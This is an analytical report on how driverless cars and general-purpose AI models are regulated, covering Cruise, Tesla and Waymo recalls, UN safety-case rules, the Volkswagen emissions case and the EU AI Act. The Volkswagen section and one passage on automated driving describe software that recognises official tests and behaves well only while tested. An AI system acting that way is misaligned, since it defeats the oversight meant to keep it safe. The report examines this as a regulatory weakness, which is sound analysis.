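The authorities therefore learned different things. NHTSA received the video file within hours, and the city's police, fire and transport departments saw the whole video and discussed the dragging with Cruise. The DMV said that Cruise had shown it only part of the video and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not determine which version the DMV had seen. Journalists saw a clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman.

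Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news stories that blamed their car for the whole accident. A Nissan had indeed hit the pedestrian first, but it was more important for regulators to know what the Cruise car did next.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to mislead them. The firm interviewed no regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, also noted that the firm's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

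Cruise's written reports were a more serious problem. It left the dragging out of its first reports under the federal crash-reporting order, although it mentioned it in its 30-day report. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation.

### Who could stop the cars?

The main steps after the crash were these:

- On 16 October NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians.
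- On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, and the Public Utilities Commission suspended its permission to carry passengers in driverless cars.
- On 26 October Cruise paused its driverless service in all other cities.
- In early November it recalled the software in 950 cars, so that they would stay where they were after a crash like this one.

The DMV could act fastest because Cruise needed its permission to operate. NHTSA had no permit to suspend, and without Cruise's cooperation it would have had to establish a safety defect before ordering a recall. But the DMV's order applied only in California, and Cruise itself decided to stop its cars elsewhere.

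Even the DMV took 22 days to act. It met with Cruise several more times in that period, and it might have acted sooner if the company had clearly described the dragging on the first day.

Cruise's driving failure was easier to correct than its lack of candour, since it had new software within weeks. It agreed to pay three fines for the lack of candour: $1.5 million to NHTSA, $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and a criminal fine of $500,000. The total of about $2.1 million was trivial compared with the more than $10 billion GM had spent on the company.

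The suspension hurt Cruise much more. OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024) reported that the chief executive and other senior managers had left by January 2024. Cruise never restarted its driverless service in San Francisco, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. GM cited the cost and growing competition, so the crash and its handling may not have been the only causes, but they set Cruise back a year while Waymo kept expanding.

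### Did Tesla's recall work?

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, in August 2021, after Teslas using it hit stopped emergency vehicles. The agency eventually identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers seemed to be a factor.

NHTSA presented its concerns to Tesla in meetings that began on 16 October 2023, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024). On 12 December, about 28 months after the investigation began, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles. Tesla described the defect as controls that might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a remote software update meant to keep drivers more engaged. Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot is again under NHTSA investigation after doubts over recall remedy* (2024) reported that Tesla nevertheless disagreed with the agency's findings.

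In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, into whether Tesla's Autopilot recall had worked. At least 20 updated cars had crashed, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). When the agency tested cars with the cabin camera covered, it could find no difference in when driver warnings began under the old and new software. Auto Dealer Today reported that drivers also had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. NHTSA asked why Tesla had left out of the recall later updates that seemed to address the same problem.

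Twenty crashes don't prove that the update failed, because a fleet of two million cars would have some crashes even if the update worked. The camera test is stronger evidence, since it compares the old and new software under the same conditions.

By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to its *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that require a garage visit reach that completion rate. But the rate only measures how many cars received the update, and NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion on whether the update made them safer.

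### Waymo's recalls

Waymo had recalled its software three times by May 2025, after its cars hit a towed pickup truck, a utility pole, and gates and chains. It has issued five more recalls since then:

| Date of recall | Vehicles | Defect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on while a school bus was still stopped with its lights flashing or stop arm out | Software update, completed before the recall |
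| April 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed down but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | Limits on where and when the cars drive, pending a final fix |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered motorway construction zones at speed | Software update in June |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed motorway lanes | No motorway driving, pending a final fix |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand | Software update, completed before the recall |

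According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the school bus defect came from an August 2025 update that changed how the software predicts what others on the road will do. The cars already had a feature to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting behind a school bus as obstructing it and make the car drive on. Neither the feature nor the update was dangerous alone, so a reviewer who examined only the new prediction method could easily have missed the problem.

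Waymo's own monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September 2025. NHTSA opened a federal investigation in October in response to "a media report", according to Michigan Public (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, separately documented 19 cases. Waymo updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November and decided on a recall on 2 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

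Incidents continued after the update. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the Austin district had counted five more in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo believed that its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating further incidents in Austin, including two in January 2026, when every affected car already had the recall software. It has not yet determined the cause, so these incidents may involve a different fault.

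The flooding recall was quicker. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove into it at reduced speed. The same day, the company restricted where its cars could go when the risk of flooding was higher, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). A company that owns its whole fleet can impose such restrictions within hours. The cars still had the fault, but they were less likely to encounter the conditions that triggered it.

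Construction zones have been harder. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past signs marking a motorway ramp as closed. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars recognise closures. On 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco area. Waymo restricted motorway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to motorways on 25 June.

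Waymo had 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, again with no collisions or injuries (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In three of them, on 9 November, its cars entered an active construction zone. Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic.

California's DMV banned Waymo from the state's motorways starting 11 November, calling the company's driverless operations an "imminent hazard". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the ban would last until Waymo showed it had corrected the problem. Waymo then restricted motorway driving in its other markets, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The two recalls came after the ban, according to Chen's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into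 closed freeway lanes* (2026).

The DMV acted much faster than it had against Cruise, and its order was narrower. Waymo's cars could still carry passengers on ordinary streets, where most of the evidence for their safety comes from. The order also requires Waymo to convince an official before its cars return to motorways. In June, by contrast, federal recall law did not require NHTSA to approve the new software before the cars went back onto motorways.

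Waymo's recalls also show that the federal system can deal with a fault before anyone is hurt. The Tesla investigation took far longer, partly because it concerned how people use a system, which is harder to establish from a car's data and easier for a manufacturer to dispute.

### Incident reports under the UN rules

UN Regulation No. 157 requires manufacturers to report critical incidents, such as a collision with another road user, to the approval authority, but it sets no deadline. It also doesn't ensure that authorities in other countries see the report, even though cars with the same software may be driving there under mutual recognition.

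A 2026 proposal would change this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturers' association OICA submitted the first text in April. That text would require the authority that granted the approval to upload the manufacturer's information in English to DETA, a secure database for approval authorities, within 14 days of receiving it. Britain's revised version in May kept the 14-day limit.

If a car approved in the Netherlands crashed in Italy because it misread a lane closure, German and French officials would find out without waiting for the press. Such sharing mattered in the Cruise case, since the DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. But the 14 days begin only when the authority receives the report, so a manufacturer that reports late would delay everyone. The public would not have access to the database, whereas NHTSA publishes the crash reports it receives.

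### Withdrawing an approval

The power to withdraw an approval is best suited to production faults, such as a factory fitting weaker brakes than the ones the authority tested. With a driving fault, every car may match the approved type exactly, but the type itself may be unsafe. The authority can still act if it shows that the system caused a collision that was reasonably foreseeable and preventable, because the regulation forbids systems to cause such collisions.

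Withdrawing approval stops sales of new cars with the system. The authority must notify every other country that applies the regulation, but the notice doesn't switch off the system in cars already on the road. Those cars have to be dealt with under national or EU recall law.

No authority is publicly known to have withdrawn a lane keeping approval. Mercedes-Benz and BMW dropped their systems for commercial reasons. The lack of known withdrawals is little evidence of how safe the systems are or how strict the authorities have been, because few cars have the systems and authorities exchange withdrawal notices among themselves. An authority could also have persuaded a manufacturer to fix a fault without any public announcement.

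The 1958 Agreement lets other countries ban a non-compliant product in their own territory without waiting for the authority that approved it to act. EU Regulation 2018/858 goes further by letting a national authority restrict a vehicle that poses a serious risk even if it meets every technical rule. The authority must also refuse to recognise an approval that another country granted in breach of the law. If member states disagree about a restriction, the European Commission decides.

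These powers let a cautious country protect its own roads quickly, but they are politically awkward to use because a ban implies that another government's approval authority did its job badly. Countries can more easily withhold consent before an approval takes effect across the EU, as several did when Tesla applied under Article 39.

### A car that recognised the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software identified a test from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure. In a laboratory, a car runs on rollers and nobody needs to steer, so the pattern is easy to recognise. The exhaust controls worked fully during the test, but the software reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times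 the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

American emissions law, unlike American vehicle safety law, requires a manufacturer to obtain a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a car. Volkswagen therefore needed approval before sale in both the United States and Europe. It got that approval for years because the authorities relied on laboratory tests that followed a published pattern. The manufacturer, or a company it paid, also did much of the testing.

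Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group. Their results, published in 2014, showed that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars in December 2014, but California officials tested them again and found little improvement. The company admitted the deception only after the EPA and California refused to approve its diesel cars for the next model year.

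Prior approval failed to detect Volkswagen's emissions cheating but later helped to expose it, because the company could not sell its new models without permission. The American authorities could also impose severe penalties. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to criminal charges in 2017 and paid $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion that included buying back owners' cars.

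### What the scandal exposed in Europe

Europe had far more of the affected cars, about 8.5 million, and had also banned such software. But it left enforcement to national authorities, and the scandal drew attention to several weaknesses in how they worked.

Manufacturers could choose where to apply for approval. Volkswagen's group held approvals from Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom, each valid throughout the EU. Manufacturers paid the technical services that tested their cars, and approval authorities also earned fees from this work, so a strict authority or service risked losing customers to a more lenient one elsewhere. This gave testers little reason to look for problems, though it doesn't prove that any of them falsified a result.

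Countries also had difficulty challenging one another's approvals. In 2016 German officials accused Fiat of using illegal software in cars that Italy had approved. The official emissions test lasted about 20 minutes, and German tests suggested that the exhaust controls in some models shut down after about 22. The Italian authorities rejected the accusation, and Germany could not withdraw an Italian approval.

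Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, is the EU's main response. It made these changes:

- Each country must test cars already on the market, with at least one test for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the previous year and a minimum of five.
- The officials who check products on the market must work independently of those who grant approvals.
- The Commission can test vehicles itself, order EU-wide recalls and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per non-compliant vehicle.
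- The Commission reviews the work of national approval authorities, and technical services face stricter audits.

Separate rules introduced an emissions test on ordinary roads in 2017, which is much harder for software to recognise.

The regulation left some conflicts of interest in place. Manufacturers can still choose their approval authority and pay for the tests. The Commission's 2016 draft would have cut the financial link between manufacturers and technical services, but the final law relies mainly on supervision.

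The market checks are also better suited to emissions than to automated driving. Germany registers about 2.8 million new cars a year, so it must carry out around 70 tests, covering everything from exhaust gases to brakes. One drive with measuring equipment can reveal a car that pollutes too much on every journey, but it would almost certainly miss a fault like Cruise's, which injured one pedestrian in five million miles.

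An automated driving system could in principle recognise a test too, for example from the foam dummies on a track. The unpredictable track tests and the road test under Regulation No. 157 make this harder. If a system behaved well in both kinds of test and badly elsewhere, an authority would have to find out from incident reports, most of which would come from the manufacturer.

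## Why do newer vehicle rules ask for a safety case?

Newer vehicle rules require a safety case because a fixed list of tests can't cover every situation a car meets on ordinary roads, and a manufacturer can tune its system to tests it knows in advance. In a safety case, the manufacturer explains in writing why its system is acceptably safe and supplies the evidence, so that someone else can look for gaps. On 24 June 2026 the UN vehicle forum adopted two nearly identical sets of rules based on this method, one for countries that use type approval and one that countries that use self-certification can adopt.

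### How a safety case is built

The writer of a safety case starts with a broad claim, such as that a robotaxi is acceptably safe on a particular city's streets by day, and splits it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. An argument explains why the evidence is enough. Without it, a reader couldn't tell whether a crucial test report was missing. The *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) from HORIBA MIRA, a British vehicle-engineering company, lists the evidence a regulator should receive: a description of the vehicles and how they operate, an analysis of their safety, test results, and proof of suitable safety management.

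A good safety case also states its assumptions, which the argument relies on without proving. It includes counter-evidence, or results that seem to contradict a claim, and explains why the claim still holds. Supporting evidence is easy to collect for almost any system, so the treatment of counter-evidence is often the best sign of how hard the writer looked for problems.

Carmakers already wrote safety cases for malfunctions under ISO 26262. MISRA is a group that publishes guidelines for vehicle software. Its *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) sets out claims for a whole transport service, covering development, manufacturing, operation, maintenance and scrapping. California now asks for a description of a safety case, and some developers of general-purpose AI models also write safety cases.

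### A stopped school bus

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. Suppose the developer of a driverless car writes this short safety case:

- Claim: on roads with limits of up to 40 mph (64 km/h), the car stops for any school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and waits until the signals end.
- Argument: the car could break this rule only by missing the bus, misreading its signals or noticing them too late. The tests show that it does none of these.
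- Evidence: the car behaved correctly in 5,000 simulated encounters, 200 on a track and 600 on public roads.
- Assumption: the car can see the signals from at least 70 metres away.
- Counter-evidence: in earlier road tests, a safety driver twice had to brake because the car was about to pass a bus with a dirty lamp. The developer retrained the software on images of dirty lamps.

An assessor might first check the 70-metre assumption. At 40 mph, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs about 62 metres to stop, so 70 metres leaves a small margin. But a bend or a parked lorry can hide a bus until the car is much closer. The assessor would want tests at 40 metres, where the car would have to brake about twice as hard, or evidence that the car slows down before blind bends.

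The road tests are also weaker evidence than they look. By the 3/n rule, 600 encounters without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of one in 200. At that rate, a fleet that meets 1,000 stopped buses every school day could illegally pass five of them a day. The simulated encounters would support a much lower rate, but only if the simulator reproduces flashing lights as a real camera sees them in low sun. The assessor would also ask whether all 600 road encounters took place after the retraining, because any earlier ones tested software that the developer has since replaced.

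The most serious flaw is in the argument, which leaves out a way the car could fail. A car can see the bus and read its signals correctly and in time, yet still drive on because another part of the software overrides the decision to stop. Something like this led to Waymo's school bus recall in 2025. More tests of how well the car recognises buses would not have revealed the problem. An assessor might find it by asking what else could make the car move, but will miss it by checking only that the developer has a test result for each of the three listed failures.

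### Why the drafters moved away from fixed tests

UN Regulation No. 157 can prescribe track tests in some detail because it covers one task, driving within a motorway lane. The 2026 rules cover all automated driving systems at level 3 and above, in cars, buses, lorries and some smaller vehicles, wherever the manufacturer has designed them to drive. It would be hard to write one set of staged tests for a campus shuttle, a robotaxi and a motorway lorry.

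Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Sidley likewise notes that the global text doesn't prescribe a single performance metric.

The drawback of this flexibility is that, under the new rules, more of the key figures will be in the manufacturer's own documents. By contrast, anyone can use the cut-in formula in Regulation No. 157 to work out which collisions a lane keeping system must avoid. The German trade magazine Autohaus, in *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, described the new rules' requirements for driving skill as modest.

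### What the 2026 rules require

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 Agreement, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 to the 1998 Agreement. Both require an automated driving system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) says in *レベル３、４自動運転に関する国際基準* (2026) that Japan proposed this benchmark.

Neither text requires manufacturers to use a particular model of the careful human driver. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* treats the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers must explain how they apply it, and no single approach is presumed to be better. This flexibility is understandable because one of the two driver models in Regulation No. 157 brakes so late, but it lets a manufacturer choose the comparison that suits it best and leaves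 it to the assessor to object.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) lists five main duties, which apply under both texts.

The manufacturer needs a **safety management system**, a set of audited processes that cover development, production, deployment and monitoring. Under the draft guidance, the auditor checks, among other things, who is responsible for safety decisions, whether those people are competent to make them, and whether the company keeps its training plans up to date.

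The manufacturer tests the system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and must show that each method gives trustworthy results. The assessor then runs "confirmatory" tests. A European Commission proposal for the guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would let the assessor choose situations inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain, and run some of them in simulation. Another Commission proposal would let the testing organisation work without accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, the usual standard for laboratory competence and impartiality.

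In a safety case, the manufacturer submits claims, arguments and evidence that the system meets the requirements. It must also show that its tests cover enough of the situations the system will encounter. The Commission suggested judging coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills needed, the types of scenario and the traffic rules, but acknowledged that none of these is sufficient by itself.

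After deployment, the manufacturer must monitor the system's performance and report critical and significant occurrences to the authorities. SAE International proposed guidance under which a performance problem would count as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity showed that it was one. That would avoid treating every clumsy manoeuvre as a danger, but the manufacturer would usually be the first to do the analysis.

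The vehicle must record safety-relevant data. A May 2026 amendment, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), specified visual images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. These images could show investigators what was in front of the car, which the recorder under Regulation No. 157 doesn't have to do.

The Canadian law firm Bennett Jones adds, in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, that a system must not rely on software that learns and modifies itself while driving. A safety case for such a system could be out of date after one journey.

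### The same rules with a different signature

The two texts are so similar that many paragraphs differ only in their paragraph number. For example, the paragraph on operating conditions in the safety case is 7.3.1.3 in Regulation No. 185 and 5.3.1.3 in the global text. The numbers presumably differ because Regulation No. 185, the type-approval text, has extra sections on applying for and granting approval. In May 2026 the drafters replaced a leftover reference to an "approval authority" in the global text with "assessment".

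Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), by lawyers at Covington, identifies who reviews the safety case as a difference between the texts. The consequences are as follows:

| | Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of the safety management system | The approval authority or its technical service | An assessor designated under national law |
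| Review of the safety case | The approval authority | An assessor designated under national law |
| Confirmatory tests | The approval authority or its technical service | An assessor designated under national law |
| Decision that the vehicle may go on sale | The approval authority | Whoever national law names, possibly the manufacturer |
| Effect in other countries | Countries that apply the regulation must accept the approval | None |

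Suppose a company submits the school bus case in a country that applies Regulation No. 185. An official can reject the argument about the three possible failures and keep the car off the market until the company improves the argument. A self-certifying country could adopt the same technical rules but let the company's own safety board accept the same document, backed by the same tests. The government might then not read it until after a crash.

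*Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes two decisions based on the same safety case. The manufacturer first decides whether the system is ready for assessment, and the authority then decides whether it may go on the road. A self-certifying country can leave out the authority's decision without changing much of the rule's text.

### What each country must still do

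Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The UN notified the treaty's parties of it on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It becomes binding after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of the 62 parties, which means at least 13, object. That is unlikely, because more than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

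A country that neither objects nor opts out will apply the regulation from that date. The European Union still has to add it to its own type-approval law, either as a requirement or as an alternative to EU rules. Countries continue to decide, under their own traffic laws, who may use a driverless vehicle on their roads and for what purposes.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, when one delegation proposed drafting only a UN regulation, the United States urged the working party not to exclude Canada, China and itself, and offered to sponsor a global technical regulation. Thirteen countries voted for the global regulation in June. It imposes no duties on manufacturers until a country writes it into national law.

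- The United States must begin a domestic process to consider adopting all or part of the text. If it decides that it can't, it must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).
- Canada may adjust the text to fit Canadian law. It would publish a draft for comment before a final regulation, according to Transport Canada's *United Nations Global Technical Regulation Automated Driving Systems*.
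- China has already published a mandatory standard for level 3 and level 4 systems, which applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, GlobalAutoRegs reports. China's representative said that the national rules build on the draft global text and add more detailed provisions.

The United States faces a particular legal difficulty, because its federal standards must be objective and whether an argument is convincing is a matter of judgement. NHTSA could probably require a manufacturer to have a safety case that covers listed topics, since anyone can check objectively whether the topics are covered. A federal standard requiring the case to be good enough would be much easier to challenge in court. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that international certification methods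 transfer to the United States only to a limited extent.

### Can a safety case be written to persuade?

The people who write a safety case usually want the product approved, and they may look harder for supporting evidence than for faults. A well-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although a safety case for the aircraft type had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved. An independent adviser had also failed to examine the work properly.

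Even a bad safety case leaves a record of the reasoning that investigators can examine after an accident. They could do this for the Nimrod, but only after its crew had died. A better safeguard is to let the assessor check the case against something the manufacturer didn't write. The 2026 rules provide for this through confirmatory tests and reports from the road. If the manufacturer predicts one illegal school bus pass in 100,000 encounters and the fleet has ten in its first month, the assessor has good reason to reopen the case.

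The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026), which represents the state agencies that license drivers and register vehicles, supported the safety case approach in its comments to NHTSA. But it wanted more protection than the global text offers, and asked for independent third-party review, approval in advance, public summaries and regular updates based on experience. Public summaries would let road-safety researchers challenge a safety argument before a crash happens, though a summary that left out the counter-evidence would be little better than the voluntary self-assessments.

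### Do assessors have the skill?

A technical service can measure a stopping distance with standard equipment, but an assessor needs to understand machine learning, statistics, simulation and human behaviour to judge a safety case for a neural network. People with those skills can often earn more working for the developers. Ahsan and colleagues compared ten American jurisdictions and found that formal permits place the heaviest demands on an agency's staff and organisation. In UN discussions about wider use of virtual tests, it is also still an open question whether authorities and technical services are qualified to judge them.

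Authorities can hire outside specialists, and mutual recognition means that not every country needs a full team of its own. Fixed tests also require expertise, because the people who write them may be just as wrong as assessors about what matters. But everyone can see an error in a published test, while an assessor's misjudgement of a confidential safety case may never be discovered.

### Would two authorities reach the same answer?

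Two competent authorities could disagree about the same safety case. If one accepts a comparison with the late-braking driver model from Regulation No. 157 and another insists on the more cautious model, the same system could pass in one country and fail in the other. The manufacturer could then apply to the more lenient authority.

In January 2026, Switzerland asked whether the regulation's paragraph on the competencies of approval authorities also applied to authorities in countries that receive an approved vehicle. Britain's representative answered that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. Receiving countries keep their general powers under the 1958 Agreement to challenge a product that breaks the rules, but proving that a safety case's argument was too weak is harder than proving that a brake failed a test.

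The drafters' main answer is a long guidance document, which can't add new obligations. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), it is meant to harmonise how manufacturers, authorities and inspection bodies apply the rules. The working party has also set up workshops where experts compare interpretations, with the first on 15 October 2026. Regulators could go further by publishing "acceptable means of compliance", methods they have agreed in advance to accept. A manufacturer could still use another method if it showed that the result was equivalent. This would restore some of the predictability of fixed tests without requiring every vehicle to take the same ones.

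### What road-safety groups and researchers thought

Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of automated driving safety, welcomed the rules in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). He expected common performance and testing requirements to prevent the fragmented national approaches that had caused confusion and extra work for developers. Richard Damm, who heads Germany's KBA and chairs the UN working party, told the news agency AFP that the rules were "not a compromise on safety".

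The FIA, a federation of motoring organisations that also governs motor sport, was more reserved. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) called the rules an important step, but described them as the start of an evolving framework, not a "definitive validation of this technology".

The European Transport Safety Council joined the Netherlands, Britain and Canada in proposing clearer wording on where a driver must be looking to count as ready to take over, and the drafting group accepted it. Another organisation, Sentient Futures, asked the working party to include animals in the definition of other road users. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reports that some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and that the working party put off the decision.

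The drafters agree with the FIA that the rules are unfinished. They left remote assistance out of the first version, although robotaxi companies depend on it when a car gets stuck. Their list for later work also includes safety case requirements, thresholds for software updates and a review of mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs describes a plan for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029, so the first approvals under Regulation No. 185 will probably come before several of these points are settled.

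## Do today's rules for general-purpose AI resemble approval or self-certification?

Most current rules for general-purpose AI models are closer to self-certification than to type approval. The European Union, California and New York make the largest developers assess their own models and disclose the results, but none of them requires official permission before release. China requires something close to permission for public chatbots, though its review is mostly about the content they produce. Three bills before the US Congress would let federal officials block a dangerous model.

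The comparison below depends on what evidence a developer must produce, who judges it, whether anyone can block a model's release, and what happens when the model changes.

### The EU's rules for the largest models

Among general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates those with "systemic risk" most strictly. It presumes a model has such risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission may therefore hear of a model before training has finished, but the developer doesn't need its approval to release the model.

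The developer must evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't specify a test or a pass mark. Most of the detail is in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the Commission. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, must show by other means that it complies with the Act.

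A company that signs must define in advance which risks it would accept. For each model, it then writes a Model Report that gives the evaluation results and explains why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must normally send this report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market, though a company acting in good faith can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. Manufacturers of lane keeping systems also set their own acceptance criteria, but they must satisfy the approval authority before the first sale, whereas an AI developer can release a model before the AI Office has finished reading the report.

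The Code also calls for independent external evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer looked early for qualified evaluators and couldn't find any. The developer chooses the evaluator, much as carmakers choose among technical services, but no authority has to designate the evaluator first.

The Code is more specific about reporting incidents than UN Regulation No. 157, which sets no deadline. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

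The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Much like NHTSA, the Commission can investigate and require recalls after release, but it also gets a written safety argument at launch, which NHTSA doesn't.

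### When a model changes in Europe

Developers update their models often. Under the Code, a developer must revise its Model Report when it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds, for example because the model has become more capable or a safeguard has failed. If the developer caused the change, it must finish the revision before releasing the new version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model hasn't changed.

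As with vehicle software, the developer is the first to decide whether a change matters. The six-month update is useful because it should catch a series of small changes that each looked harmless. The UN rules for vehicles have no routine check of the current software every six months.

The rules are different for a company that modifies another company's model. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, it takes on a model developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. A company that fine-tunes the model on medical records with 10²¹ operations uses one ten-thousandth of the threshold, so it does not take on those duties.

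Exempting modifications that use less than a third of the computing power needed to train the original model spares thousands of small firms from duties meant for a handful of developers. But computing power is a poor measure of danger here, because training a model with downloadable weights to stop refusing harmful requests costs very little. Under a similar rule for cars, a garage could disconnect the brakes without affecting the approval if the work took less than a third of the time needed to build the car.

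### High-risk systems, and why cars are mostly outside

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive uses, such as software that ranks job applicants. These systems need a conformity assessment, which is usually closer to self-certification than to type approval. In most of the listed uses, the provider checks its own documents and quality management, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which serves roughly the same purpose as the label beside an American driver's seat. Some biometric systems need assessment by an outside body if the provider hasn't fully applied the official standards. AI that serves as a safety component in certain products, such as lifts, is assessed under the law for that product, which can also require an outside body.

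A substantial modification requires a new assessment. But for systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. UN Regulation No. 157 has no equivalent way to clear changes in advance.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

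The Act leaves most vehicle AI to Regulation 2018/858 and related type-approval law. Lawmakers didn't want to interfere with a sector that already had its own authorities, tests and enforcement, and a carmaker would otherwise have faced two assessments of the same braking software. The Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules on AI safety components. The exclusion doesn't cover general-purpose models themselves, so if a carmaker builds a large language model into its voice assistant, the model's developer still has its duties under the Act.

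### California and New York

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

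No official has to accept any of this before release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including for false statements about risk. SB 53 therefore requires roughly what is voluntary under NHTSA's self-assessment, and adds a penalty for companies that break their own promises. But because each company writes its own framework, it can make compliance easier by keeping the framework vague.

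A "substantially modified" model needs a new transparency report, but the law doesn't define the phrase. Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a change counts as substantial. Under UN Regulation No. 156, the manufacturer also makes the first assessment, but an authority has at least audited its procedure.

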